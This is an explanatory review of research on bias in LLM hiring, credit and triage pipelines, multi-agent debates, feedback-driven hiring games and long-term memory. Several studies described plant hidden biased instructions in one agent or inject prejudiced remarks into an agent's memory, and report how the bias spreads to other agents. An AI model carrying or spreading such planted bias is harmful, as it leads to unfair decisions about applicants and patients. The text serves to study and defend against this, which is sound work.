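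A chain that generates its own test cases can also create false differences. The model that adds a signal might accidentally make the candidate sound less qualified, and the candidate would then correctly rank lower. Yashwant and colleagues try to prevent this by writing the qualifications first. If the ranking stage also uses a language model, they recommend one from a different family, because a model may rank text in its own style higher.

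### Stages owned by different firms

The experiments above require access to every stage, but the stages may belong to different companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulations on such systems in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They argue that a résumé parser can be unbiased on its own but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and cutoff.

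Suppose a parser leaves the "current job" field blank for anyone who is on a career break. The blank is accurate, and the parser's vendor finds no errors. A ranking model from another vendor treats a blank as a lack of recent experience and subtracts a few points, which makes no difference to most employers. One employer sets a high cutoff, and those few points exclude many parents who took time off to care for children. None of the three companies would find the problem by checking only its own part.

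Each party has only some of the access that an audit needs.

| Party | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | The design of their own component | A view of how each employer uses it |
| Employers | The choice of vendor, the settings and the cutoff | Access to the vendors' algorithms |
| Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed | Applicant data that an audit may need | Any obligation to share it |
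| Independent auditors | The evaluation | Full access to private systems and training data |

Sharma and Molamohammadi describe several problems with applying regulation to such chains. New York City's Local Law 144 leaves it unclear what an auditor must examine when a system combines a parser, a ranking model and a cutoff. An employer that audited only the ranking model could report a ratio of 0.9 for a chain whose overall ratio is 0.73. Vendors have no duties under the law and can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. They also update their components at different times, so an annual audit may describe a combination that no longer exists.

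Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could see enough to audit the integrated system, even if all of them cooperated. That seems too pessimistic about detecting a gap between groups. An employer that knows its applicants' groups can compare final selection rates without seeing inside any component, and it can submit paired applications to its own system. Their argument is stronger for finding the cause of a gap, because swapping the text between a parser and a ranking model requires both vendors to record what passes between them and to accept substitute text. An employer could demand this in its contracts, although a small one may have little bargaining power.

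Outsiders can test only the finished product. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), an investigation of two commercial recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. It also found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. If one group of applicants uses AI writing tools more than another, this scoring pattern would create a gap between the groups. A paired test that changes only the name would miss that gap, because the rest of the text would be the same in both versions of each CV.

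## Groups of agents that decide together

In some proposed systems, several models discuss a case and reach a joint decision. Each model usually answers alone first, then reads the others' answers and reasoning before answering again. This repeats until the models agree or reach a fixed limit on rounds, and then a vote, a designated member or a final model call decides the outcome. Unlike a one-way chain, a discussion lets members revise their answers. It also requires separate model calls, whereas Morla and colleagues simulated a panel within one call.

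Researchers compare the group's decisions with those its members make alone. Emergent bias is a disparity in the group's decisions that the members' separate disparities do not account for. To identify it, a tester has to know what the members would produce without any discussion, which is not simply their average. Suppose three models independently approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and the majority decides. If *p* is each model's approval rate:

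majority's approval rate = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Suppose three models decide independently, and each approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. A majority vote then approves 64.8% of A and 50% of B, so voting alone widens the gap from 10 to 14.8 points. If each model instead approves 90% of A and 80% of B, voting narrows the gap from 10 to 7.6 points. A tester should therefore compare the models' joint decisions with a majority vote of their separate answers, as well as with each model's own answers.

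### Small typical changes and a few large ones

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three different models on financial predictions. The groups drew on ten models from five companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twelve groups predicted whether each of 488 people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, and eight groups predicted whether each of 763 German bank customers was a high credit risk.

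The groups used two forms of discussion. In "memory", members saw the others' answers and refined them over successive rounds. In "collective refinement", each member drafted an answer alone and then revised it after reading the other drafts. Discussion stopped when all three members agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, which was rare, the last member's answer became the group's answer.

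The researchers calculated the absolute difference between men and women on six measures, including accuracy, precision (the share of yes predictions that are correct) and the true positive rate (the share of real yes cases that the model predicts as yes). Three groups show the range of results on the Adult data.

| Members and their accuracy gaps | Group's gap with memory | With collective refinement |
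|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (10.9 points), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.8), Mistral Nemo (11.5) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.5), GPT-4.1 Mini (10.8), GPT-4.1 (10.9) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Grok 4 (15.8), Claude Sonnet 4 (8.0) | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The group in the top row has an accuracy gap about 2 points larger than the largest gap among its members. This could be emergent bias, but it could also be chance. If the group and a member disagreed on a tenth of the 488 people, the difference between their gaps would have a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers also required reasons from the groups but told the single models not to give any, so some of the change may come from written reasoning instead of discussion.

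These are records of different people, not paired cases, so an accuracy gap can arise even if gender has no effect on the answers. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. A program that answered no for everyone would be correct for about 70% of the men and 89% of the women, a 19-point gap that is larger than any in the table.

To summarise all the groups, Madigan and colleagues calculated:

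proportional change = (group's gap − member's gap) / member's gap

| Gap between men and women in | Adult: median | Adult: 95th / 99th percentile | German credit: median | German credit: 95th / 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3% | +38% / +129% | −8% | +45% / +131% |
| Equalised odds | −29% | +41% / +65% | −28% | +43% / +61% |
| Precision | +6% | +418% / +921% | +10% | +170% / +414% |
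| F1 (precision and true positive rate combined) | −21% | +142% / +215% | −27% | +100% / +141% |
| True positive rate | −80% | +63% / +127% | −80% | +69% / +135% |
| False positive rate | −12% | +221% / +656% | −16% | +238% / +666% |

The typical group had a slightly smaller accuracy gap than its members and a much smaller gap in true positive rates. Only the precision gap was usually larger for the group. In the most extreme case, a group's precision gap was about ten times a member's.

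The extreme increase of 1,013% is less alarming than it sounds because it was measured from a small starting gap. On the Adult data, Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 2.3 points, while its group with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 25.6 points with memory. But Claude Sonnet 4 alone had a gap of 27.7 points, so the group's gap was 8% smaller than that member's. The group's gap was within the range of its members' gaps, so emergent bias isn't needed to explain it.

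The extremes also rest on very few results. There are 72 comparisons on the Adult data (twelve groups of three members, each under two forms of discussion), so the 99th percentile depends on the two largest.

A bank still shouldn't rely on an average, because it will use one particular group of agents. Even if the median change is −3%, the bank's own group could be one of the exceptions. The bank should test the exact combination of models and discussion rules it plans to use, and report the gaps in percentage points as well as proportional changes. If one configuration looks much worse than the rest, the bank should test it again on new people, since the worst of many noisy results usually overstates the true problem.

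### Group triage with only the race label changed

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested group decisions on paired versions of 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's race. Five copies of the same model each assigned an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, discussed the case for two rounds and passed their ratings to a final model call. The researchers repeated this with five models and four communication structures: a full network in which every copy reads all the others, a ring, a chain, and a hub that exchanges messages with the others.

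In all 20 combinations, the group treated Black patients as more urgent on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A gap of 0.05 equals moving one patient in 20 up a level.

| Model | Gaps before discussion, across the four structures | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.033 to 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| Mistral | 0.022 to 0.086 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| MedGemma | 0.033 to 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
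| Phi-4 | 0.014 to 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Llama | 0.047 to 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. The average gap across all 20 was 0.044 both before and after discussion. This is good evidence that discussion does not remove a shared bias, but there is no sign that it generally adds to one.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that each model has at least one structure that amplifies its bias. The first answers cast doubt on this. Members gave them before communicating, so the structure could not have affected them, but Mistral's gap still varied between 0.022 and 0.086. That chance variation is larger than any change between the first answers and the final decision.

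Discussion can hide disagreement between agents. In one case, three of the five agents at first rated the Black version of the patient one level more urgent than the White version, and the other two gave both versions the same rating. After one round of discussion, those two had joined the majority, so the final ratings were unanimous.

Late corrections did not work. Telling the final model call to be fair, or removing all mention of race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the agents' ratings already reflected the patient's race. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing the race label before any agent read the case made the two versions identical and barely affected accuracy, although other details can still reveal race.

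Dividing the work into roles may not change much either. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, compared one GPT-4o-mini call with nine agents that assessed simulated disaster patients, allocated beds and audited the allocations. Of 1,152 pairs in each condition, 6.9% received different outcomes with one call and 6.1% with nine agents, a gap that chance could easily explain. The study does not report how often outcomes differed when nothing within a pair was changed, so some of these differences may be run-to-run noise.

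The separate auditors flagged many more decisions than a single model checking its own work. But when they could review only one decision at a time, the share of biased outcomes they reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first raised it to 91.7%.

### Planting a bias in one member

Another way to study groups is to make one member biased on purpose and see how far the effect spreads. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with predictions of whether students would pass or fail. They secretly instructed selected agents to favour one gender in borderline cases, and measured:

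favour bias strength = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's

If the instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises men's from 30% to 35%, the score is 15 points. The score is the change in the gap between the two rates, so it excludes any gap that existed before the instruction.

The most complex system had three language model agents. One explained patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a third, the judge, intervened only when that prediction differed from a conventional statistical model's. The researchers biased each agent separately and then all three together. These are the results for mathematics students when the instruction favoured women.

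| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | Effect with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Only two of the five models here support the researchers' claim that agents amplify one another's bias beyond the sum of the separate effects, and GPT-5.4's excess is small compared with the uncertainty. The excess is clear for Gemini 3, and the design explains it. A biased judge alone has little influence because few cases reach it, and an unbiased judge can overrule a biased predictor. When both are biased, the predictor creates more disagreements with the statistical model, and the judge settles them in the same direction.

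Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a bias in a hiring panel of four agents. Each agent scored résumés from 1 to 5 on a different aspect, such as experience or impact, and the agents shared their scores and reasons over several rounds. The test covered 200 pairs of jobs and résumés, each in 40 versions signalling different genders and ethnicities. When one agent had hidden instructions to favour stereotypical outcomes, the others became biased too and stayed biased after the researchers removed it. Using a mixture of models did not prevent this.

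These experiments show what one biased member can do, but not how often a group would have one. The lasting effect in the hiring panel matters most for systems that keep a record of their discussions, because a biased agent's arguments would remain there after the agent was replaced.

### Who talks to whom

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) controlled the planted bias more tightly by replacing an agent's answer with a prepared one. The prepared answer was yes for every man and no for every woman, with an openly sexist reason. They tested this in groups of five identical agents predicting income, reoffending and hospital readmission, using 1,000 real records for each, and compared every run with one that had no planted answer.

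| Network | What each agent reads | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All four others | Majority |
| Mesh | Three others | Majority |
| Star | The centre writes to four outer agents, which reply to it | Centre |
| Chain | Only the previous agent | Last agent |
| Cycle | As in the chain, with the last agent's answer returning to the first | First agent |

Planted answers had the most effect in chains and cycles and the least in the two densely connected networks. With Qwen3-8B, the most easily influenced model, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates changed by up to 70 points in a chain and 61 in a cycle. In the fully connected network, it changed by at most 25 points, even with four of the five answers replaced. Majority voting explains part of this resistance, but individual agents in dense networks also changed their answers less often. An agent in a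 dense network reads several other opinions besides the planted one, while an agent in a chain reads only one.

The effect also depended on where the answer was planted. In the star, planting it at the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while planting it in one to three outer agents changed almost none of the centre's final decisions. In the chain, the effect was generally larger when the answer was planted closer to the end, where fewer agents could correct it.

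Qwen3-8B moved towards the bias, whereas Gemma-4-26B-A4B often moved away from it in chains and cycles. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions in a chain, but the gap between men and women changed little because the flips went in both directions.

Dense networks do not always protect a group from bias. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, had agents divide probability among three invented people, for example to decide who should get an organ transplant. As agents read earlier agents' reasons, their preferences became more lopsided, often most sharply in the fully connected network. The two studies' results probably differ because of where the bias starts. Many connections dilute one agent's unusual opinion, but if all the agents share a slight bias, each additional message reinforces it.

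### How a debate tips into a biased consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this reinforcement with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Agents choose between options A and B. Let *m* be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, so that *m* = 0 is an even split and *m* = 1 means everyone chooses A. Ignoring random variation in small groups, the next round's value is:

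*m*(next) = tanh[ (*λz* × *m* + *h*) / *T* ]

Here *λ* is how strongly agents conform, *z* is the number of others each agent reads, *h* is an agent's own preference for A, and *T* is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the agents' answers are. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1 but barely changes small inputs, so near an even split, each round multiplies the lean by about *λz*/*T* and then adds the agents' own preference. The lean levels off if *λz*/*T* is below 1 and grows until nearly everyone agrees if it is above 1.

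Suppose *h*/*T* is 0.05, so that an agent deciding alone chooses A 52.5% of the time. The share choosing A then changes as follows.

| *λz*/*T* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 53.7% | 54.4% | 54.7% | 54.8% | 55% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 57.4% | 66.7% | 80.8% | 92.9% | 98% |

The same slight preference has little effect in one group and almost entirely determines the decision in the other. In real groups of three to ten agents, the change around the threshold is gradual, and the decision can go either way by chance.

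Based on the model, having agents read fewer peers or raising the temperature may prevent a biased consensus. In Okawa's experiments, low temperatures produced more biased agreement. Auditors, however, often want a low temperature because it makes decisions repeatable. Mixing different language models weakened the consensus, although the hiring panel's planted bias persisted despite such mixing. Okawa's estimates suggest that some models, including GPT variants, conform little to their peers or move away from them on gender questions.

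### What abstract choices say about real cases

Okawa tested the theory on choices between two symbols and on assigning tasks to "Jane" or "John", with further tests on stock portfolios and on judging AI-written answers. The choices between symbols and between names have no correct answer, so no evidence stops the agents once they start to favour one option. Real cases include evidence, such as a patient's symptoms or an applicant's qualifications, which adds to *h* in the equation. If this evidence strongly favours one decision, the agents reach that decision for both versions of a case. A small demographic preference can change the outcome only when the evidence is nearly balanced.

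The triage results are consistent with this. Agents that shared a preference reached agreement, but the average gap did not grow. Okawa's model is therefore useful for choosing which cases to test (borderline ones), but it cannot predict the size of a gap in hiring or medicine.

The transplant-style choices transfer even less well. Li and colleagues told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which an employer would normally forbid, and required them to rank people they knew little else about. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, rises whenever the probabilities become more unequal, so a move from 60/20/20 to 70/20/10 counts as more bias whoever is favoured. They found that the final choices of one four-agent chain favoured younger, female and Black people overall, but the rising Gini score does not measure that preference.

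*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) used stereotype questions and reported that communication could spread bias to over 80% of agents and amplify stereotypes more than threefold. Agents can therefore pick up a stereotype from one another, which is a reason to run a paired test on the real task, where they may have much stronger evidence to rely on.

### Conversation as a measuring device

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, used conversations to measure the fairness of a single model. They argue that isolated questions are unreliable because superficial changes, such as how a prompt lists the answers, can reverse a model's apparent bias. So they measured how the model responded to disagreement, not whether its answers were biased.

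Two copies of the same model answer a question separately. One copy has an identity, for example "You are a Black physician", and the other has none. Each then reads both answers, without being told which was its own, and answers again. The measure is:

shift rate = share of disagreements after which an agent adopts the other's previous answer

The researchers tested whether an assigned identity makes an agent more stubborn by keeping the identity secret from the other copy and measuring how often the agent with the identity gave way. They tested whether a speaker's identity affects how persuasive it is by comparing how often the neutral copy gave way when it knew the identity and when it did not. For example, the neutral copy might adopt a Black speaker's answer 30% of the time without knowing the speaker's race and 36% when it knows, compared with 30% and 32% for a White speaker. Revealing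 the race then adds 6 percentage points for the Black speaker and 2 for the White speaker, a difference of 4. Subtracting the anonymous rates removes the effect of any difference in what the two speakers wrote.

Across eight models, three sets of questions and 8 million conversations, agents with an assigned identity generally held their positions more firmly. The effect was consistent across all three sets for ten combinations of model and identity, mostly Black or older identities in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families. GLM 4.7 Flash gave way more often to speakers identified to it as Black than to those identified as White, and more often to women than to men when the speaker had the role of a person instead of an AI assistant.

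An isolated question cannot reveal such a pattern, because the model has no other agent to agree or disagree with. But as in Cao and colleagues' tests, the identity is the agent's own, not that of a person it is judging. The results are more relevant to two-agent hiring systems like Gao and Jiang's, where a paired test could also count how often the employer's agent changes its decision.

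## Repeated decisions with feedback and memory

A hiring system may keep a record of how its earlier hires turned out and read it before the next decision. Such a system can develop a preference between groups that it did not start with, because the record covers only the people the employer hired. The selective labels problem that hampers audits therefore also affects whom the system hires next.

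### One unlucky hire

Suppose that 90% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, would succeed at a job. A manager who doesn't know this hires one person at a time, always from the group with the higher estimated success rate:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

The added numbers start both groups' estimates at 50% and keep a single result from pushing either one to 0% or 100%. The manager's first hire happens to be from group A, and that hire fails.

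| Hire | Group | Result | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | A | Fails | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | B | Succeeds | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | B | Succeeds | 33% | 75% |
| After 40 | B since hire 2 | 35 of 39 succeed | 33% | 88% |

After the second hire, it would take three failures in a row for B's estimate to fall to A's. The chance that it ever falls that far is about one in a thousand. The manager ends up with a good estimate for B and a very poor one for A, which is based on one person. Further hiring doesn't correct the mistake, because all the new evidence is about B.

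The same thing can happen without a failure. If the first hire from A succeeds, A's estimate rises to 67% while B's stays at 50%, and the manager will probably never hire from B.

A more careful manager would sometimes test the group that looks worse. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) simulated a standard rule of this kind, Thompson sampling, which picks each group with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best. After the first two hires in the table, the rule would give A a 17% chance of getting the third job. If B's next four hires all succeeded, A's chance would fall below 4%. In simulations with four equally good groups, the rule still concentrated on one of them.

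People behave similarly. In the larger of two experiments, participants chose partners from four invented groups, each of which helped 90% of the time. They picked their favourite group in about 20 of 40 rounds. Afterwards, they estimated on average that the group they rated best had helped 84% of the time and the group they rated worst 52%. Participants who met equal numbers from each group gave estimates of 90% and 68%. Some of the gap therefore comes from ranking each person's guesses before averaging them, but free choice widened it from 22 to 32 points. The gap was 35 points among participants who only watched someone else's choices and results, so the bias seems to come from the one-sided sample rather than the act of choosing.

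### The hiring game

In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2024), Bai, Griffiths and Fiske turned this idea into a hiring game for people. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues from Princeton and the University of Chicago gave the same game to language models. They presented the study at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026.

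The prompt tells the model that it is a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each village. The model picks an applicant, is immediately told whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point for each success. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. The 20 jobs fall into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither.

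Invented names help keep familiar stereotypes out of the game. This precaution is sensible because *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meanings of option labels bias how models explore the options.

To measure segregation, the researchers calculate how evenly each group's hires are spread over the four types of job:

entropy of a group's jobs = −Σ share × log₂(share)

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the four groups

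A group whose hires are spread evenly across the four job types has an entropy of 2 and adds nothing to the index. The entropy is 1 if the hires are split equally between two types and 0 if they are all of one type. An index of 2 therefore means that every group works in only one type of job. The researchers calculate the index for each run, then average it over 30 runs.

| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
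|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly among four job types. The models still segregated the groups far more than random assignment or people did. A second measure, of how much jobs differ between groups within a run, gives the same order, with 0.29 for random assignment, 0.56 for people and 0.69 for the models.

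Newer and larger models segregated more within every family the researchers compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, which must therefore have scored no higher than random assignment. By contrast, newer models usually do better than older ones on stereotype questions such as those in BBQ. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results, so they are more likely to repeat a choice that worked. A model whose choices didn't depend on past results would look fairer in this game, but it would also learn poorly when groups or jobs really differed.

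The index also doesn't measure how many jobs each group gets. If a model hired a Tufa for all 40 vacancies, the Tufas would have an even mix of jobs, and the index would be undefined for the other three groups. A group hired only once counts as completely segregated. Testers should report the number of hires per group beside the index.

The game gives models unusually strong reasons to sort people by group. The applicants have no résumés, so a model can only learn from the results by linking them to the applicants' villages. Models are also told that jobs may require different kinds of skills. Segregation didn't lower the models' scores, because every choice was equally good. Real employers wait months to find out whether a hire worked out, and they know much more about each applicant. The experiment is good evidence that models generalise about groups from a handful of results, but it can't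 show how large the effect would be in a working résumé screener.

### Early commitment

An even simpler game shows how quickly models settle on one option. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times in each game. Each visit to either planet had a 25% chance of gold coins. The prompt listed all earlier visits and their results, and the researchers ran the game 200 times in each condition.

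The models almost always chose X first. At the least random setting, they then chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of failures, or roughly two times in a run with about 75 failures. GPT-4.1 switched after 9%.

Making the models' answers more random weakened the pattern but did not remove it. When the researchers set one planet to give a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models found the better one and chose it in at least 95% of rounds at the least random setting. Committing early is therefore efficient when one option is better, but it becomes a fairness problem when the options are groups of equally able people, because the model seldom goes back to check.

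These models could output only one character per choice, so they could not reason in writing. The hiring game allowed written reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning reduced segregation in most of the newest models, though the reduction was often not statistically significant.

### Averages that hide segregation

In the planet game, people chose X 49% of the time on average, and DeepSeek chose it 50% of the time at one setting. However, DeepSeek's average came from runs that were nearly all one-sided. The standard deviation between runs was 0.45 for DeepSeek and 0.18 for people. It would be 0.50 for a model that visited only X in half the runs and only Y in the other half.

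The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose two groups each get ten jobs per run, and half the jobs are for doctors and half for janitors.

| | Group A: doctors / janitors | Group B: doctors / janitors | Stratification index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 0.53 |
| Run 2 | 1 / 9 | 9 / 1 | 0.53 |
| Both runs pooled | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 |

With two types of job, the highest possible index is 1. An auditor who pooled the runs would find perfect equality, because opposite runs cancel out just as opposite flips do in a rate gap. The segregation shows up only if the auditor calculates the index within each run and then averages the results. For simpler measures, the auditor should likewise average the size of the gap in each run, ignoring its direction.

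An employer that uses such a system has only one run. If that run happens to disadvantage a group, applicants from that group are still disadvantaged there, even though another employer's copy might favour them.

A within-run index can't distinguish a bias the model picked up during the run from one it had at the start. To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues compare each group's mix of jobs across runs. Their across-run score is 0 if the group has the same mix every time, and rises as the mixes diverge.

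| Pattern | Index within runs | Index after pooling | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group gets an even mix of jobs | Low | Low | Low |
| The same groups get the same jobs in every run | High | High | Low |
| Each run segregates the groups differently | High | Low | High |

The models' average across-run score was 0.52, compared with 0.47 for people. The researchers conclude that the models learned a new pattern in each run. That conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.60, but not Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly. Claude scored 0.30, although it segregated more than almost any other model. If it had matched groups to jobs at random in each run, it would have given a group a different type of job in about three-quarters of comparisons. Its much lower score suggests that it usually gave the same groups the same types of job.

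A separate check for initial preferences points the same way. The researchers asked for just one hire, with no earlier results, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. They pooled the 400 answers for each model and got indexes between 0.026 and 0.234, which they describe as well below the random baseline. But that baseline of 0.25 applies to runs of 40 hires. The index that chance produces with four types of job is approximately:

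chance level ≈ 3 / (2 × hires per group × ln 2)

This gives 0.22 for ten hires per group, close to the published baseline, but only 0.02 for 100. Claude's 0.234 is about ten times the figure for 100 hires. Claude probably had some initial preferences, though picking one group so often that the others had few hires would also raise the index. The preferences could come from the prompt, which lists the four villages and then the jobs in four lines, one for each type. A model might match the two lists in order, and early successes would then reinforce the match.

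The evidence of a newly learned bias is much stronger for Gemini, whose pooled index was below 0.04. Both checks are worth running on any system that learns from feedback, as long as the chance level is calculated for the same number of decisions.

### Which remedies worked

Wu and colleagues tried to make the models explore more by raising the sampling temperature to 1.5. This had no significant effect on three of the four models tested, and the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, still scored 0.91. Making a model's wording or choices more random evidently doesn't make it deliberately test the neglected groups.

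Lowering everyone's chance of success to 10% worked better, since repeated failures can lead a model to try someone else. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning but was still 1.23 with direct answers. GPT-4o was the fairest model at this success rate. The researchers then gave each job a more realistic rate, between 6% and 87%, based on the model's own estimates. GPT-4o's index rose to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

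Extra information about the candidates also lowered the index. In a version about resettling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index for ethnic groups by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. However, the researchers assigned ages and education at random, and the index covered only ethnicity, so some models may have started sorting people by age instead of ethnicity.

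Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had mixed success. The most effective remedy paid a bonus for variety on top of the point for a successful hire:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group for that type of job)

Almost every model then distributed the jobs more evenly than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. The size of the bonus explains much of the more even distribution. After four Tufas in doctor-type jobs, hiring a fifth earns a bonus of 0.2, while hiring the first Aima earns 1. The difference of 0.8 is almost as large as the average of 0.9 points per hire, so a model trying to maximize points should rotate the groups regardless of what it has inferred about them.

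The bonus therefore changes whom the model hires without necessarily changing the inference behind those choices. It also makes the model use group membership in every decision, which anti-discrimination law may forbid in real hiring. When the researchers ran a version in which each group really was suited to one type of job, the bonus also reduced the number of successful hires.

A real employer could instead remove names and other clues to group membership from the stored results, so that the model can't use them to generalise about groups. The game could not test this because its applicants had no other characteristics.

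### Prejudice in long-term memory

Memory can also carry a bias from someone else. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models with three memory systems. The systems store each user request with the model's reply, then retrieve relevant entries when a new request arrives.

Each simulation lasted 100 turns. The requests were exam questions, and another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced remark. In these remarks, the user might blame a personal setback on a demographic group, express patronising concern about one, or present a stereotype as a statistic. The question stayed the same, so the remark looked like background information.

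Before the first turn and after every 20 turns, the researchers tested the model on decisions about people, such as predicting a salary or rating a borrower's reliability. The test contains 3,776 items in nine areas, including race, gender, age, religion and disability. Within each scenario, only the demographic trait changes. During these tests, the model could read its memory but not add to it, so the tests did not affect the next 20 turns.

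The model gives each person a score from 0 to 100. The measure of bias is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores:

bias score = √[ average of (group's average − overall average)² ]

If three groups average 60, 66 and 72, the bias score is 4.9. Like the stratification index, it doesn't show which group does worse.

Bias grew most in some of the larger open models and stayed fairly flat in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It also grew little in the small Llama 3.2 3B. Ma and colleagues think small models pick up less from their context, which is consistent with the hiring game, where weaker models drew fewer false conclusions.

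Prejudice about one trait also affected decisions about others. When the researchers planted only one kind of bias and measured another, the score rose in 70% of the pairings. Random drift would have raised it in about half, so bias does spread between areas, but far from always. For example, remarks that portrayed poor people as unreliable often came before larger penalties for racial minorities. Remarks about age often reduced other biases, perhaps because they made the model concentrate on speed and efficiency.

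To limit the damage, the researchers had a separate model check memory entries and attach a warning to suspicious ones, naming the type of bias and whom it favours. The table shows how much the bias score grew over 80 turns when 30% of the requests contained prejudice.

| Deciding model and memory system | No warnings | Warnings from DeepSeek-V3.1 | Warnings from Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +2.55 | +6.25 |
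| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.05 | +1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +0.98 | +1.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LangMem | +2.43 | +1.10 | +2.55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Letta | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.21 |

Warnings from the stronger checker cut the growth in bias by 43% to 55%, but bias still grew in every case. The small checker was unreliable and sometimes made the bias worse. A fixed instruction to stay neutral reduced the growth by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude with LangMem. The instruction often made models overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which also raises the bias score.

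The study is inconsistent about when the check takes place. Its introduction describes labelling entries before they enter memory, while the method section describes checking them as the model retrieves them. The results support labelling prejudiced entries, but they don't establish that checking entries before storage is better than checking them at retrieval.

Neither kind of check would catch the bias in the hiring game. An entry recording that a Weki was hired as a doctor and earned no points is true and contains no prejudice. The distortion comes from missing results, so a checker would have to count how many people from each group the system has tried. In the example of the unlucky first hire, the counts were 1 and 39. A system that condenses its results into a general lesson, such as "group A struggles in this job", would lose these counts. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether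 chance results influence agents' later decisions through the lessons they write for themselves.

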